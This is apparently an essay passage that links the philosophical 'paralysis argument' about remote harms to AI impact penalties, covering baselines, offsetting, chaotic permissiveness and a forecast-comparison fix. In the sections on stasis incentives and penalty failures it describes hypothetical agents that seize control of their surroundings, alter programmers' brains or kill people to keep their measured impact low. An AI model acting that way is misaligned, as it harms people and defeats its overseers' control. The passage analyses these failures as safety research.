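For someone who gives harms and benefits equal weight, equally likely good and bad effects cancel in expectation, so the decision to drive depends on the value of the milk. If harms count for more, the expected total is negative and gets worse as k grows, because there are as many harms as benefits. The exact weight hardly matters. If a death you cause counts only 1 per cent more than a life you save, the drive scores −0.01k, which is −1,000 when k is 100,000. Someone who refuses to run over one person to save five seems to need a weight of more than five.

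The random walk of 10,000 steps shows how this differs from the original worry. The walk typically ended only about 80 steps from zero, in an unknown direction. When harms count double, about 5,000 harms and 5,000 benefits add up to about −5,000.

MacAskill and Mogensen use a method from Seth Lazar to apply the three claims to someone who doesn't know what will happen. You rate each possible outcome by how strongly your moral reasons favour it, including reasons not to be the one who does the harm, and then choose the act with the best probability-weighted average. This is the expected-value calculation with a different scale of value. A non-consequentialist could reject this method, but would then need another account of when it is wrong to risk someone's life.

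### The Dice of Fortuna

The main thought experiment is meant to show that we already reason like this. A sealed box contains two enchanted dice, and you don't know how many sides they have or what numbers are on them. If you shake the box, you get a dollar. Somebody's life will be saved if the total is below average, and somebody will die if it is average or above. MacAskill and Mogensen think that on standard non-consequentialist views you clearly ought not to shake the box, and that driving to the supermarket is closely analogous.

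The example has a small flaw. Only 15 of the 36 rolls of two six-sided dice total less than 7, and the other 21 kill someone, so a consequentialist would leave the box alone too. A fair coin avoids this problem. If heads kills and tails saves, tossing it scores −2 × ½ + ½ = −½ for the non-consequentialist, and 0 plus a dollar for the consequentialist. Most of us would probably still refuse to toss it, which suggests that the asymmetry between harm and benefit is part of ordinary morality.

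The coin differs from the drive in one way that matters. Perhaps nobody is in danger if you leave the coin alone, whereas just as many people die on the roads if you stay at home.

### Harms that nobody could foresee

Lenman's view that unforeseeable effects needn't be of moral concern would defeat the paralysis argument, but it is hard to say what "unforeseeable" means. It can't mean "not certain to happen", because then the risk of killing someone by driving drunk wouldn't matter morally. It might mean "too improbable to bother about". MacAskill and Mogensen ask us to imagine a button that gives you a modest benefit but might kill one person, with a probability just below whatever threshold Lenman chooses. Before pressing it, you learn that it might instead kill a million people, with the same probability. You should obviously reconsider, so no single probability threshold works for every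 harm. We have to consider both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, which the paralysis argument already does.

Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, considers a better version of Lenman's reply, in which the constraint against doing harm covers only harms close enough to the act. When a driver runs over a pedestrian, we don't say that the driver's parents did it, or the neighbour who delayed her with a chat. Unruh accepts a limit of this kind but doesn't think it avoids paralysis, since you can foresee that some people will die because of your drive, even if you can't foresee who or when. Similarly, you have a strong reason not to pour an unknown chemical into a well if you know it will eventually turn poisonous, even if you know nothing about the victims.

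This seems right about the well. But pouring in the chemical makes people who drink from the well more likely to be poisoned, while the drive doesn't seem to make anyone's death more likely. On Greaves's definition, the poisoning is a foreseeable effect, unlike the road deaths.

### Harms that come about through other people's choices

If Max, the child born because of a delay, kills someone with his car, it sounds odd to say that you killed that person. Warren Quinn suggested that the doctrine shouldn't cover harms that are remote from what we do and more directly traceable to somebody else's wrongful act.

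MacAskill and Mogensen answer with an example in which you are an arms trader. A brutal dictator wants to buy weapons from you to use against civilians, and will buy them from a competitor if you refuse. Most people think you should refuse anyway, and the natural explanation is that you would do harm by selling the weapons, even though someone else would pull the trigger. They quote Foot, who says that "having someone killed is not strictly *killing* him" but that it seems morally just the same.

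The trader case shows only that another person's choice doesn't always remove your responsibility. The trader knows what the weapons are for and hands them over himself, while Quinn was writing about remote harms. But Quinn's restriction probably wouldn't let non-consequentialists escape the paralysis argument, because many harms happen without anyone acting wrongly. For example, Max may pass on an infection without knowing that he has it. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 later deaths caused, and 900 of every 1,000 prevented, come about through somebody's wrongdoing, and we leave these out. The remaining 100 deaths caused and 100 prevented give a score of −200 + 100 = −100 for every 1,000, so the milk is still not worth it.

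### Long and convoluted chains

Fiona Woollard holds that you do harm only if every fact in the sequence between your behaviour and the harm is of the right sort. Roughly, each fact must be about something happening rather than failing to happen, though some failures, such as a heart that stops beating, also count. The sequence from a drive to a death in 2300 is so long that it almost certainly includes a fact of the wrong sort, so perhaps you wouldn't count as doing the harm.

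To answer this, MacAskill and Mogensen describe a magician's box that contains millions of mechanisms. Nobody knows how they work, but if you press the button on top, the person in the middle of the front row will die. Pressing it is plainly killing, whatever the number or nature of the links between the press and the death. MacAskill and Mogensen don't claim to know where the reasoning about links goes wrong, only that it must go wrong somewhere.

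A forum post, *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, suggests that practical reasoning uses a narrower idea of causing than "made a difference to who was born". In this narrower sense, the writer's mother caused his or her birth by marrying the father, but the mother's schoolteacher didn't. Causing someone's existence requires making certain combinations of genes more likely than the alternatives. This idea works well for the magician's box, since pressing the button makes the death certain, while a drive to the supermarket barely changes the odds of any later death. It works less well for Hitler's parents, who also could not have made a dictator more likely than any other child, though few of us want to say that they killed anyone.

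### Harms to people who would not otherwise exist

The non-identity problem seems to offer another way to avoid paralysis. If you harm a person only when she would have been better off had you acted differently, the drive can't have harmed anyone who exists because of it and has a life worth living.

MacAskill and Mogensen point out that many philosophers reject this view of harm, and that those who believe in constraints are especially likely to reject it. They also doubt that the view would help soon enough. The people Max injures needn't owe their existence to the drive, and MacAskill and Mogensen expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by the drive also exists because of it. This reply is enough for their argument, because k doesn't have to be astronomical. If only ten deaths on each side occur while the two futures still share some people, the drive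 scores −10.

### Acts that make nobody's prospects worse

For any particular person, now or in the future, driving to the supermarket is as likely to prevent her death as to cause it. The drive makes nobody worse off in expectation, and you get your groceries. If no alternative would give anyone better prospects without giving someone else worse ones, the drive is what philosophers call *ex ante* Pareto optimal. Perhaps you can then justify it to everyone, since nobody had reason to object at the time.

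MacAskill and Mogensen reject this because of a case from Frances Kamm. A community considers buying an ambulance with an on-board computer that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save more patients inside. Everyone is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so buying it improves everyone's chances of survival. Buying it still seems wrong, and for the same reason that running over the person on the path to the beach seems wrong.

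Unruh thinks the reply can survive this case, and develops it with three examples about a motorway bridge:

- Ann puts a rock on the rail, where it is likely to fall on the traffic.
- Ann finds a rock already there and doesn't remove it.
- Ann finds a rock already there and replaces it with an identical one, which will probably fall at a different moment.

The constraint forbids putting the rock there. When Ann replaces a rock, she may cause the death of a driver who would otherwise have lived, but the drivers were already in just as much danger. Unruh argues that everyday acts are similar in their remote effects. They change who dies without raising anyone's risk of dying, as shaking the bag does in Barry and Cullity's lottery.

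Suppose each of a billion future people has a one-in-a-million chance of dying because you drove and the same chance of being saved. On average, that makes 1,000 deaths caused and 1,000 prevented, and in MacAskill and Mogensen's sum the deaths caused count double. If we instead look at the net change in each person's risk, it is zero for everyone, so there is no harm to count double.

*The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh 2023) supports this by pointing out that it is easier to justify harming somebody who would have suffered the same harm anyway. But if the harms you cause still count even slightly more than those you allow, multiplying the difference by a large k brings paralysis back. Non-consequentialists need the extra weight to disappear completely. Unruh also argues that it does where behaviour doesn't increase anyone's risk of suffering harm, because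 the reason against doing harm is then no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The drive to buy milk then scores −k + k = 0, the same as staying at home, so it is permissible.

Unruh handles the ambulance case by applying the constraint to each kind of harm separately, not to a person's overall prospects. The ambulance raises everyone's risk of being run over by one. A better chance of treatment compensates for this, but a compensated harm is still a harm. Unruh contrasts this with a community that buys an extra ordinary ambulance, which will cause some accidents, and also pays for driver training that prevents as many. This is permissible, and nobody's risk of any kind of harm goes up.

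This is the most promising of the replies, but it has drawbacks. It seems to imply that the arms trader has no special reason to refuse the sale, because the dictator will get his weapons anyway and the sale puts the civilians in no more danger. Unruh suggests in another context that being complicit in a threat may be objectionable even if it doesn't amount to doing harm. That could explain what is wrong with the sale, but it is an additional principle. The reply also depends on how we divide up kinds of harm. If "death in a road accident" counts as one kind, an ambulance that runs over a few pedestrians and saves many crash victims lowers everyone's risk of dying that way.

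More seriously, it works only for effects that are as likely to go one way as the other for each person. Driving to the supermarket seems to qualify, apart from foreseeable risks such as hitting a pedestrian. Giving away bednets may not, because if saving children from malaria leads to a larger population, it may raise some people's risk of going without water. On Unruh's strict version, the good done to the children doesn't cancel that. So the constraint could apply again to the donor, who already couldn't tell whether she would do more good than harm.

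*On Cluelessness* (Williamson 2022), a thesis from the Australian National University, also answers the paralysis argument by revising the doctrine of doing and allowing, with the aim of giving plausible verdicts under risk and uncertainty. It uses cluelessness against consequentialist accounts of right action too. Only someone who thinks the doctrine survives the paralysis argument can take both positions.

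### Permission to take ordinary risks

A simpler response is that people must be allowed to take some risks with others' lives. For example, we allow cooking with gas even though it could blow up the house next door. Unruh bases this permission on Woollard's idea that your body and belongings wouldn't really be yours if morality stopped you from using them whenever somebody might get hurt. The permission doesn't cover someone who enjoys dropping stones from a balcony, because they would lose little by giving it up.

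A ban on every act with remote effects would be a far greater burden than a ban on gas cookers. Even so, Unruh doesn't think the permission to impose risks extends that far, because it covers only small risks. A drive is very unlikely to kill a pedestrian today, but it is almost certain to lead to somebody's death eventually.

### Living for the distant future

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different way to avoid paralysis. The argument assumes that the good you are trying to do is small compared with the unforeseen effects. This is true of buying milk and even of saving a child, but it might not be true of work to prevent human extinction, because its benefits would also be spread over the whole future. If the expected benefit exceeds the extra weight given to the harms, you may act.

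But this permits only acts that serve the long-run future. Buying milk is permissible only if it keeps you fit for that work. MacAskill and Mogensen accept that this is extraordinarily demanding, and say that consequentialism demands the same. Non-consequentialists would therefore have to give up their common objection that consequentialism asks too much of people. MacAskill and Mogensen don't consider this much of a loss, since they never thought the objection had much merit.

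The escape may permit fewer acts than they suggest. Suppose a project will do either a certain amount of good or an equal amount of harm. A consequentialist should support it if the chance of good is above one half. If harms count double, the chance has to be above two thirds, and if they count five times as much, above five sixths. Friederich's example of cutting nuclear stocks, which might make a first strike more attractive, suggests that it is often hard to be that confident. Someone who believes in constraints might look for a long-term project that meets the standard, fail to find one, and end up doing nothing.

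### Why doing nothing scores zero

Staying at home scores zero only because we classify its consequences as things you allow. The future itself doesn't justify the zero, since it contains as many accidents and murders if you sit still as if you don't. If sitting still also counted as doing harm, it would score −k too, and the choice would again depend on the milk. The doctrine of doing and allowing therefore privileges inaction, as designers of AI agents do when they measure an agent's impact against a world in which it does nothing.

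You can sometimes make things happen, rather than merely allow them, by staying still. Jonathan Bennett imagines that an earthquake throws you on top of somebody, who will suffocate unless you move. If you stay where you are, you kill her. On Bennett's account, you make something happen if explaining it requires mentioning a fact about your behaviour that rules out most of the ways you could have moved. Lying still rules out nearly all of them. By this test, if you stay at home, you also make the particular history that follows happen, because nothing else you might have done would have led to it.

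MacAskill and Mogensen reply that a whole history can depend on your sitting still even if no single event in it does. Suppose that sitting still leads to three events, and that each alternative leads to exactly two of them, with each pair equally common. Each event then happens in two thirds of the alternatives, so you don't make any one of them happen by sitting still, but you do make it the case that all three happen together.

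Bennett's test is ingenious, but it seems to treat driving to the supermarket and sitting on the sofa alike, whether we describe the events narrowly or broadly. If you sit still, a particular person born in 2300 would have been born under hardly any of the alternatives. A broader event, such as somebody dying on the roads on a certain day in 2300, would probably happen whatever you did, so neither driving nor sitting still makes it happen.

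Their other reply is that Bennett's test is wrong about staying still. Suppose that if Henry stays still, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. If Henry stays still because he is daydreaming, the test implies that he kills Bill, which sounds false. In Quinn's version, Henry is also holding a net that will catch five falling people if he doesn't move. It seems permissible for him to stay still and let Bill die, even though killing one person to save five is normally wrong.

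MacAskill and Mogensen admit that they don't know what makes the earthquake case a killing, so they are not fully confident that the argument recommends stillness. If it doesn't, they think it would recommend something nearly as bad, such as giving in to every impulse and never planning anything. Unruh also doubts that non-consequentialists gain much by denying that stillness is special. If every option does harm, they should presumably choose the one that does the least, and Unruh expects this to lead to the same demanding concern for the future. But that follows only if we can tell which options do less harm in the long run, and we can't tell whether driving to the supermarket does less than staying on the sofa.

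## Why a penalty on changing the world stops telling plans apart

The paralysis argument supports inaction because it counts inaction as zero. Designers of AI agents often count inaction as zero on purpose, because they want an agent that does its task and otherwise leaves the world alone.

### Why designers want a general penalty

The goals people give an AI leave out almost everything they care about. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that a very powerful AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or cure someone's cancer by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. Its designers could add "and don't kill anyone" to the goal, but then they would also have to rule out imprisoning people and making them unhappy, and the list grows as the AI becomes more capable.

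A general penalty is meant to make the list unnecessary. Shutting down the internet and killing a patient are bad for different reasons, but both change the world far more than the task requires. A penalty on change would apply to both, even if nobody had thought of either. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, who has designed several such penalties, called this research "minimalistic value alignment". Human values are complicated, but a rule of thumb such as "have a low impact" might be easier to capture.

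There are two reasons to think it would be. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, say that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to make things worse than better. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that people may agree about what counts as a big change even when they disagree about what is good. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have said that invading Poland would have a large impact.

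### The formula

In its simplest form, the agent's reward at time t is

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ × d(sₜ, bₜ)

where:

- sₜ is the state of the world at time t.
- R_spec is the reward that the designers specified for the task.
- bₜ is the baseline, the state the world would be in at time t if the agent had done nothing.
- d is the distance between the two states, which measures the agent's impact.
- λ (lambda) is a number, zero or greater, that fixes how much reward each unit of distance costs.

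Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup and a vase stands in its path. Going round the vase earns 10, and going through it earns 10.1 because it is slightly quicker. Moving the cup counts as a distance of 1, and breaking the vase adds 5. If λ, the weight on the distance penalty, is zero, the robot breaks the vase. If λ is 1, going round scores 10 − 1 = 9 and going through scores 10.1 − 6 = 4.1, so the robot goes round, although its designers never mentioned vases.

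*Test cases for impact regularisation methods* traces the vase example to the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and says that almost any proposed impact measure handles it correctly. But in the usual version of the test, the world is a small room, and nothing that happens there affects anything outside it.

### Choosing the baseline

"What would have happened otherwise" can mean several things. The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started. But the world also changes without the agent, and an agent that loses reward for every difference from the starting state has an incentive to stop other people from changing anything.

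Most proposals therefore use the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. Lindner and colleagues illustrate a different problem with this baseline, using a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent earns its reward by taking the vase off before it falls. The vase breaks in the baseline, so its survival counts as an impact. After collecting the reward, the agent can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this offsetting.

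A third baseline compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. This removes the agent's incentive to put the vase back, but also its incentive to undo changes that it should undo. If it opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind would then knock over a vase, it receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of safety, since an agent that stops steering a car on a motorway will crash.

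### The history of the proposals

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out much of the idea in online posts about "reduced impact" AI. In one of them, *Reduced impact AI*, he imagines that a comet is heading for Earth and that governments have built a giant laser on the moon to vaporise it. An AI that avoids impact has a reason not to aim the laser well, because saving the Earth would have a large impact.

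The 2017 paper that Armstrong introduced in *Paper on reduced impact ideas* describes a way round this. One AI, Alice, works out the laser's horizontal coordinate and another, Bob, works out the vertical one. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so giving the right coordinate has almost no impact. Both therefore give the right coordinate, and the laser hits. This approach fails if the AIs are robots that can walk around and notice each other.

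Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's goal as U = u − μR, which is the same formula with different letters. They require the task reward u to have an upper limit but put no limit on the penalty R, so that the agent can't justify an enormous impact by an even larger gain.

Another example from these early discussions is an AI whose task is to paint every car pink. The designers want it to use ordinary paint, not tiny machines that paint the cars and then keep copying themselves. But even ordinary paint will make people ask what happened to their cars. If the penalty covers their surprise, the AI has a reason to stop them from noticing. If the designers exempt everything that follows from the cars being pink, they also exempt whatever the machines do after painting. To exempt the surprise but not the machines, the designers seem to need a view about which consequences people mind, and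 they had hoped to avoid needing one.

Later proposals changed how to measure distance. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and others developed, counts how many states of the world the agent can no longer reach, compared with the baseline. Attainable utility measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Both treat breaking a vase as worse than moving a cup, because the break can't be undone.

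### How the penalty stops working

Everything done or not done physically affects all possible futures, which Armstrong and Levinstein call the fundamental challenge for the whole approach. The particles will be in different places, and the differences grow with time. Whichever route the robot takes across the room, it delays somebody and disturbs the air. If the penalty covers a long enough period, both routes might end up at a distance of 1,000 from the baseline, while doing nothing remains at 0.

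| | Task reward | Distance from baseline | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful route | 10 | 1,000 | −990 | 9 |
| Destructive route | 10.1 | 1,000 | −989.9 | 9.1 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ at 1, the robot stays where it is. With λ at 0.001, it goes through the vase. No value of λ makes it take the route that spares the vase, because the penalty lowers both routes' scores by the same amount and the destructive route always scores 0.1 higher. Changing λ only affects whether the robot moves at all, which it does when λ is below 0.0101.

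Including the broken vase in the distance makes little difference. The robot takes the careful route only if that route scores better than both doing nothing and breaking the vase. If the careful route's distance is D and breaking the vase adds 5, the careful route beats doing nothing when λ is below 10/D, and it beats breaking the vase when λ is above 0.1/5 = 0.02.

| Distance of careful route | Distance of destructive route | Values of λ that select the careful route |
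|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.02 to 10 |
| 100 | 105 | 0.02 to 0.1 |
| 400 | 405 | 0.02 to 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 1,005 | none |

The range of suitable λ shrinks as the remote changes build up, and disappears when D reaches 500. In general, a suitable λ exists only if the destructive plan exceeds the other plan by a larger percentage in distance than in reward. Here its reward is 1 per cent larger, so destroying the vase has to add more than 1 per cent to the distance.

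This makes it hard to choose λ in practice. The obvious method is to start λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might lower it in a million small steps without any effect, then on the next step go straight past the safe values to dangerous ones. Worse, there may be no safe values, because even the fact that the AI had done something might be reported and commented on, and so affect economic policy and the future of AI. Lindner and colleagues reach the same conclusion about chaotic environments, where the agent either does nothing or causes side effects that the penalty fails to prevent.

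Both outcomes have counterparts in the philosophical argument. The robot that stays still is like someone who accepts the paralysis argument, since the penalty for any action's remote effects exceeds whatever good the task could do. A penalty on change is even harsher than MacAskill and Mogensen's scoring, which gives some credit for saving a life, because it penalizes saving a life as much as ending one.

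The robot that breaks the vase illustrates Lenman's claim that foreseeable effects are "a drop in the ocean". Breaking the vase adds 5 to a distance of 1,000, so the two routes get almost the same penalty. But unlike the woman at the roadside, the robot's designer has no doubt about which route is better, so the problem lies only in the penalty formula.

### How changed births fill up the distance

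Naiff and Goel connect the two problems. They point out that even lifting a finger could change who is conceived, and cite Greaves on the same difficulty in moral philosophy.

Changed births alone would be enough to cause the failure. Suppose the distance increases by one for every person who would not otherwise have been born and by one for every person the robot kills. Suppose also, as in the earlier illustration, that each changed person changes a hundred conceptions, so that everyone is different from the fifth generation on. A thousand years contains 40 generations of 8 billion people. The first four are almost the same with or without the robot's trip, and the other 36 contain entirely different people, so the distance is about 288 billion.

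If the robot kills somebody on its way to the cup, the distance goes up by about one part in 288 billion. So if the deadly route earned even one part in 10 billion more reward, the robot would take it at any λ low enough to let it move.

A fine-grained measure can still pick out a very large disaster for a while. If a catastrophe changed everyone's life at once, all 40 generations would be different, and the distance would be 320 billion instead of 288 billion. That 11 per cent increase is more than enough to rule out a plan whose reward is 1 per cent higher. But the catastrophe changes only four more generations than the trip to fetch the cup does. Over 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations, the gap is about 0.1 per cent, and no value of λ would make the robot prefer fetching the cup safely.

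A shorter period avoids this, as the first rows of the table suggest, but then the penalty leaves out any harm that takes longer to appear. A robot that buries a leaking barrel would receive no penalty if the poison reached the water supply a day after the cutoff.

Measuring something larger than individual people doesn't necessarily help either. Naiff and Goel describe a problem from Armstrong in which an AI finds that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact means the amount of mass that ends up somewhere else, killing every human has a trivial impact by comparison.

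Lindner and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which an AI runs a chemical plant and the penalty depends on the mass of the waste it releases. The AI may then choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing λ doesn't fix this, because the AI closes the plant if λ is high and makes the same choice of reaction if it is lower. This failure happens without any chaos, so a designer who solved the problem of remote effects would still face it.

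### When doing nothing also has an impact

Staying still gives the robot a distance of zero only under some baselines. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. To make this a real possibility, they imagine sending the "on" signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. A world where the AI is on but does nothing still differs from this baseline, because the AI uses electricity and people look at it and talk about it.

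If those differences also grow to 1,000, the scores with λ at 1 are −990 for the careful route, −989.9 for the destructive one and −1,000 for doing nothing. The robot now breaks the vase at every value of λ, as it would with no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein try to limit the effect of the AI's presence by putting it in a sealed box, so that nobody outside can tell whether it is on. They also reject simple distances between exact states of the world in favour of other measures.

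These failures might not show up in testing. An agent with a crude model of the world predicts that fetching a cup will move the cup and change little else, and the penalty works as its designers intended. A more capable agent also predicts how fetching the cup will affect the weather. Lindner and colleagues expect the pressure towards inaction to grow as agents get better at prediction. They don't think designers should respond by making agents worse at it, since an agent has to predict side effects to avoid them.

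They point out that sensitivity matters less for some actions than others. If firing a weapon changes everything, little is lost when a penalty stops the agent from firing. But moving around also changes everything, and an agent has to move to do almost any task.

### Chaotic permissiveness and stasis incentives

Once an agent acts at all, the penalty may not deter it from doing things that its designers would never allow. This is known as chaotic permissiveness. Suppose the AI that paints cars needs dry weather. Driving to the first car will eventually rearrange the whole atmosphere, so the penalty for changing the weather is already about as large as it can get. Steering a storm away from the cars and onto a village then adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty could cover only effects the agent can predict, but a careless version of that rule would permit poisoning a river as long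 as the agent didn't know who would drink from it.

The opposite danger is that the agent works hard to keep its distance small. Designers call this a stasis incentive. After painting the cars, the AI might build machines to control the weather so that nothing it does later can disturb the weather. It might alter its programmers' brains so that they behave as they would have without it, or spread through the galaxy to hold everything in place. Curing cancer lowers the death rate, so an AI that cures it might kill enough people to bring the rate back up.

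The penalty favours such plans. Suppose that by taking control of its surroundings the robot can fetch the cup for a reward of 10 and keep the distance down to 50. With the two routes at a distance of 1,000, this plan is the best option for every λ from about 0.0001 to 0.2. A penalty meant to limit what the robot does would instead reward it for gaining as much control as possible. This failure seems to me more worrying than a robot that does nothing, which would only be useless.

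### Penalties on current agents

Recent experiments on side effects mostly involve language-model agents, which write code and operate computers. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found that a penalty for side effects reduced harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent among agents that share resources, partly because the agents did less to help each other, as one would expect from the formula.

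Side effects are common enough to be worth reducing. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) reports that coding agents keep rewriting code that is already sound. Before stopping, even the most restrained model made changes totaling roughly eight times the size of the original codebase, and the worst made more than thirty times. This measure of distance from a starting state works well because it covers only a small codebase and leaves out wider effects, such as which people are conceived. The study didn't test a penalty based on the measure.

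Some recent work reduces bad behaviour without penalising change in general. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents cross operational boundaries. Giving them guidelines and specially built tools cut such misbehaviour by up to 52 per cent without hurting their performance. *RLVP* (2026) penalises an agent for breaking particular rules, such as that it must read a file before changing it or must not repeat a request that somebody has just refused. In a test with a small model, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, and the agent took about three times as many productive actions, so passivity doesn't explain the improvement. However, the model rarely completed the tasks with or without the penalty.

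A penalty can also be too strong when butterfly effects play no part. *RLNVR* (2025) describes training a language model with several penalties at once, for faults such as repetition and empty responses. Together they outweighed the reward for good text, and the model learned to echo simple text because that was safest. Cutting the penalties by 60 to 75 per cent restored the balance. Lowering λ worked because the penalties were still larger for bad text than for good text.

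The rules in *RLVP* tell plans apart for the same reason. Whether an agent reads the file first doesn't depend on anything that happens a century later. But somebody has to write each rule, and the general penalty was meant to cover the harms that nobody had thought to write down.

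## What the replies to cluelessness suggest for AI impact penalties

A general penalty would have to exclude the changes that every plan makes to the distant future but still count the changes people would object to. Greaves's argument from mirror stories does something like this for moral choices by removing unforeseeable effects from the comparison between two acts and leaving the foreseeable ones. Naiff and Goel cite Greaves but don't discuss this argument, so how far it applies to impact penalties is mostly inference.

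### Signed and unsigned differences

In the mirror stories, the possible dictator adds −pD and +qD to the case for helping, where D is how much worse he makes the future and p and q are the woman's credences in the two stories. The two terms cancel when p and q are equal, but only because they have opposite signs.

A distance is never negative, so opposite effects that cancel in expected value still add to an expected distance. Suppose a robot's trip across a room might lead to a dictator, with probability p, or prevent one, with probability q. Either way the world ends up at a distance D from the baseline, so the two possibilities add pD + qD to the expected penalty. If p and q are both 0.01 and D is 1,000, they add 20 to the expected distance but nothing to the expected value of the trip, because the equal credences cancel. None of the designers puts it this way, but this is probably the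 main difference between the two problems.

To see what this implies for an impact penalty, suppose that if the agent does nothing, a storm will destroy either 100 houses in a village or none, with even odds. The agent could drive a van across the county, which would stir the air enough to change which storm forms but leave the odds the same. It could also seed the clouds to make the storm certain to hit the village, or certain to miss it.

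| Act | Houses destroyed | Expected change in houses destroyed | Expected distance from doing nothing | Probability shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving the van | 0 or 100, even odds | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Seeding so that the storm hits | 100 | +50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Seeding so that the storm misses | 0 | −50 | 50 | 0.5 |

Because the storms with and without the van are independent, they do the same damage half the time and differ by 100 houses the other half, so driving the van has an expected distance of 50. All three acts have the same expected distance, so no value of λ, the weight on the penalty, would make the agent prefer driving the van to wrecking the village.

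The expected change distinguishes all three acts. But to use it as a penalty, designers would have to specify that losing houses is bad, and do the same for everything else they care about, which is the list they hoped to avoid writing. The probability shift, which measures how far the odds change, distinguishes the van from the cloud-seeding and requires designers to decide only that houses are worth tracking, not whether they are good.

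### Comparing forecasts instead of worlds

To find the expected distance, the agent pairs each possible world in which it acts with one in which it doesn't, measures the gap in each pair and averages the gaps. To find the probability shift, it makes one forecast for acting and one for doing nothing, then measures the gap between them. Stuart Armstrong's post *The mathematics of reduced impact* says the agent must estimate each probability before subtracting. Otherwise, an agent that suspects its act will move a hurricane, but has no idea where, would already know that the difference is large.

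The distinction is easily lost in what looks like a change of notation. Armstrong and Levinstein propose listing billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and grouping together all worlds in which these have the same values. Their penalty is the largest difference, over all the groups, between a group's probability if the AI is on and if it is off. Naiff and Goel restate this proposal and suggest, as one possible measure, the *expected* size of the largest gap between any variable and its baseline value. With the number of destroyed houses as the only variable, driving the van scores 0 on the original version and 50 on the restated one. The restated version therefore brings back the failure that the original avoids.

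Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter in a very close election. He votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They think this should count as low impact, since all sorts of minor things could have swung an election that close. A penalty that compares forecasts gives this result as long as the AI had no reason to connect apricots with Alice. If it knew that apricots would win him over and that his vote would decide the election, its choice of breakfast would move Alice's chance of winning from perhaps 0.5 to 1. The AI would in effect have chosen the winner, so the penalty should be large.

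The same change fixes the penalty in the example of the robot that fetches a cup. Suppose the penalty adds up the probability shifts for the cup, the vase and some remote matters such as next year's weather. Moving the cup adds 1, breaking the vase adds 1, and the remote shifts add 0.001 on either route. The careful route then scores 10 − 1.001λ and the destructive one 10.1 − 2.001λ, so the robot takes the careful route at any λ between 0.1 and about 10. When the penalty covered every remote difference and the distance had grown to 1,000, no value of λ made the robot take the careful route. The range doesn't shrink as the period gets longer, provided the remote shifts stay small.

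This result depends on how finely the agent divides the outcomes. Armstrong and Levinstein note that their variables create more groups of worlds than there are particles in the reachable universe, but they don't discuss the trouble this causes for both ways of measuring the gap. Suppose acting leaves open 1,000 equally likely outcomes and doing nothing leaves open 1,000 entirely different ones. No single group's probability differs by more than 0.001, so their penalty is tiny, although the probability shift is 1. Their measure would detect an AI that forces the world into one particular state, which is what they mainly fear, but not one that does damage in thousands of unpredictable ways.

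The probability shift goes wrong in the opposite direction. An agent that simulated a million futures for each option would almost never find two in the same group, so it would estimate a shift of 1 for everything it might do. Shiller makes the underlying statistical point that a sample has to be large relative to the number of categories. For example, you may learn little from sampling five hundred people if the population is divided into billions of kinds.

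A designer could avoid this by comparing a few variables at a time, but this would miss some combinations. For example, if an act makes storms hit two villages on the same night instead of on different nights, each village's odds of being hit stay the same, but the rescue services can no longer reach both.

### A test in a small chaotic world

Lindner and colleagues recommended in 2021 that a penalty average over all disturbances that don't come from the agent and compare the resulting probabilities. They knew of no penalty that did so, but Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, had already built a similar measure to grade agents after training.

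SafeLife is a game on a grid whose cells follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, a living cell with two or three living neighbours survives, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Small changes can therefore spread a long way. An agent earns points by building or removing certain patterns. Other patterns earn it nothing, and it can easily wreck them by accident. Some boards contain "spawners", which create living cells at random.

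To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley let the board run for 1,000 steps after the agent finishes and record how often each kind of cell occupies each square. They do the same for a copy of the board on which the agent never acted. They then calculate the earth mover's distance between the two sets of averages, which measures how much would have to be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other.

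On a board without randomness, two runs in which the agent does nothing give a difference of zero. With spawners, they differ by roughly 10 per cent of the average number of random cells. This error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so 100,000 steps would reduce it to about 1 per cent.

One set of boards contains both random patterns, which grow back after a disturbance, and oscillating patterns, which do not. If a safe agent has to disturb something, it should disturb the random patterns. Comparing averages leads to the same choice without anyone having to specify that oscillating patterns are more valuable, because only the damage to them still shows up 1,000 steps later.

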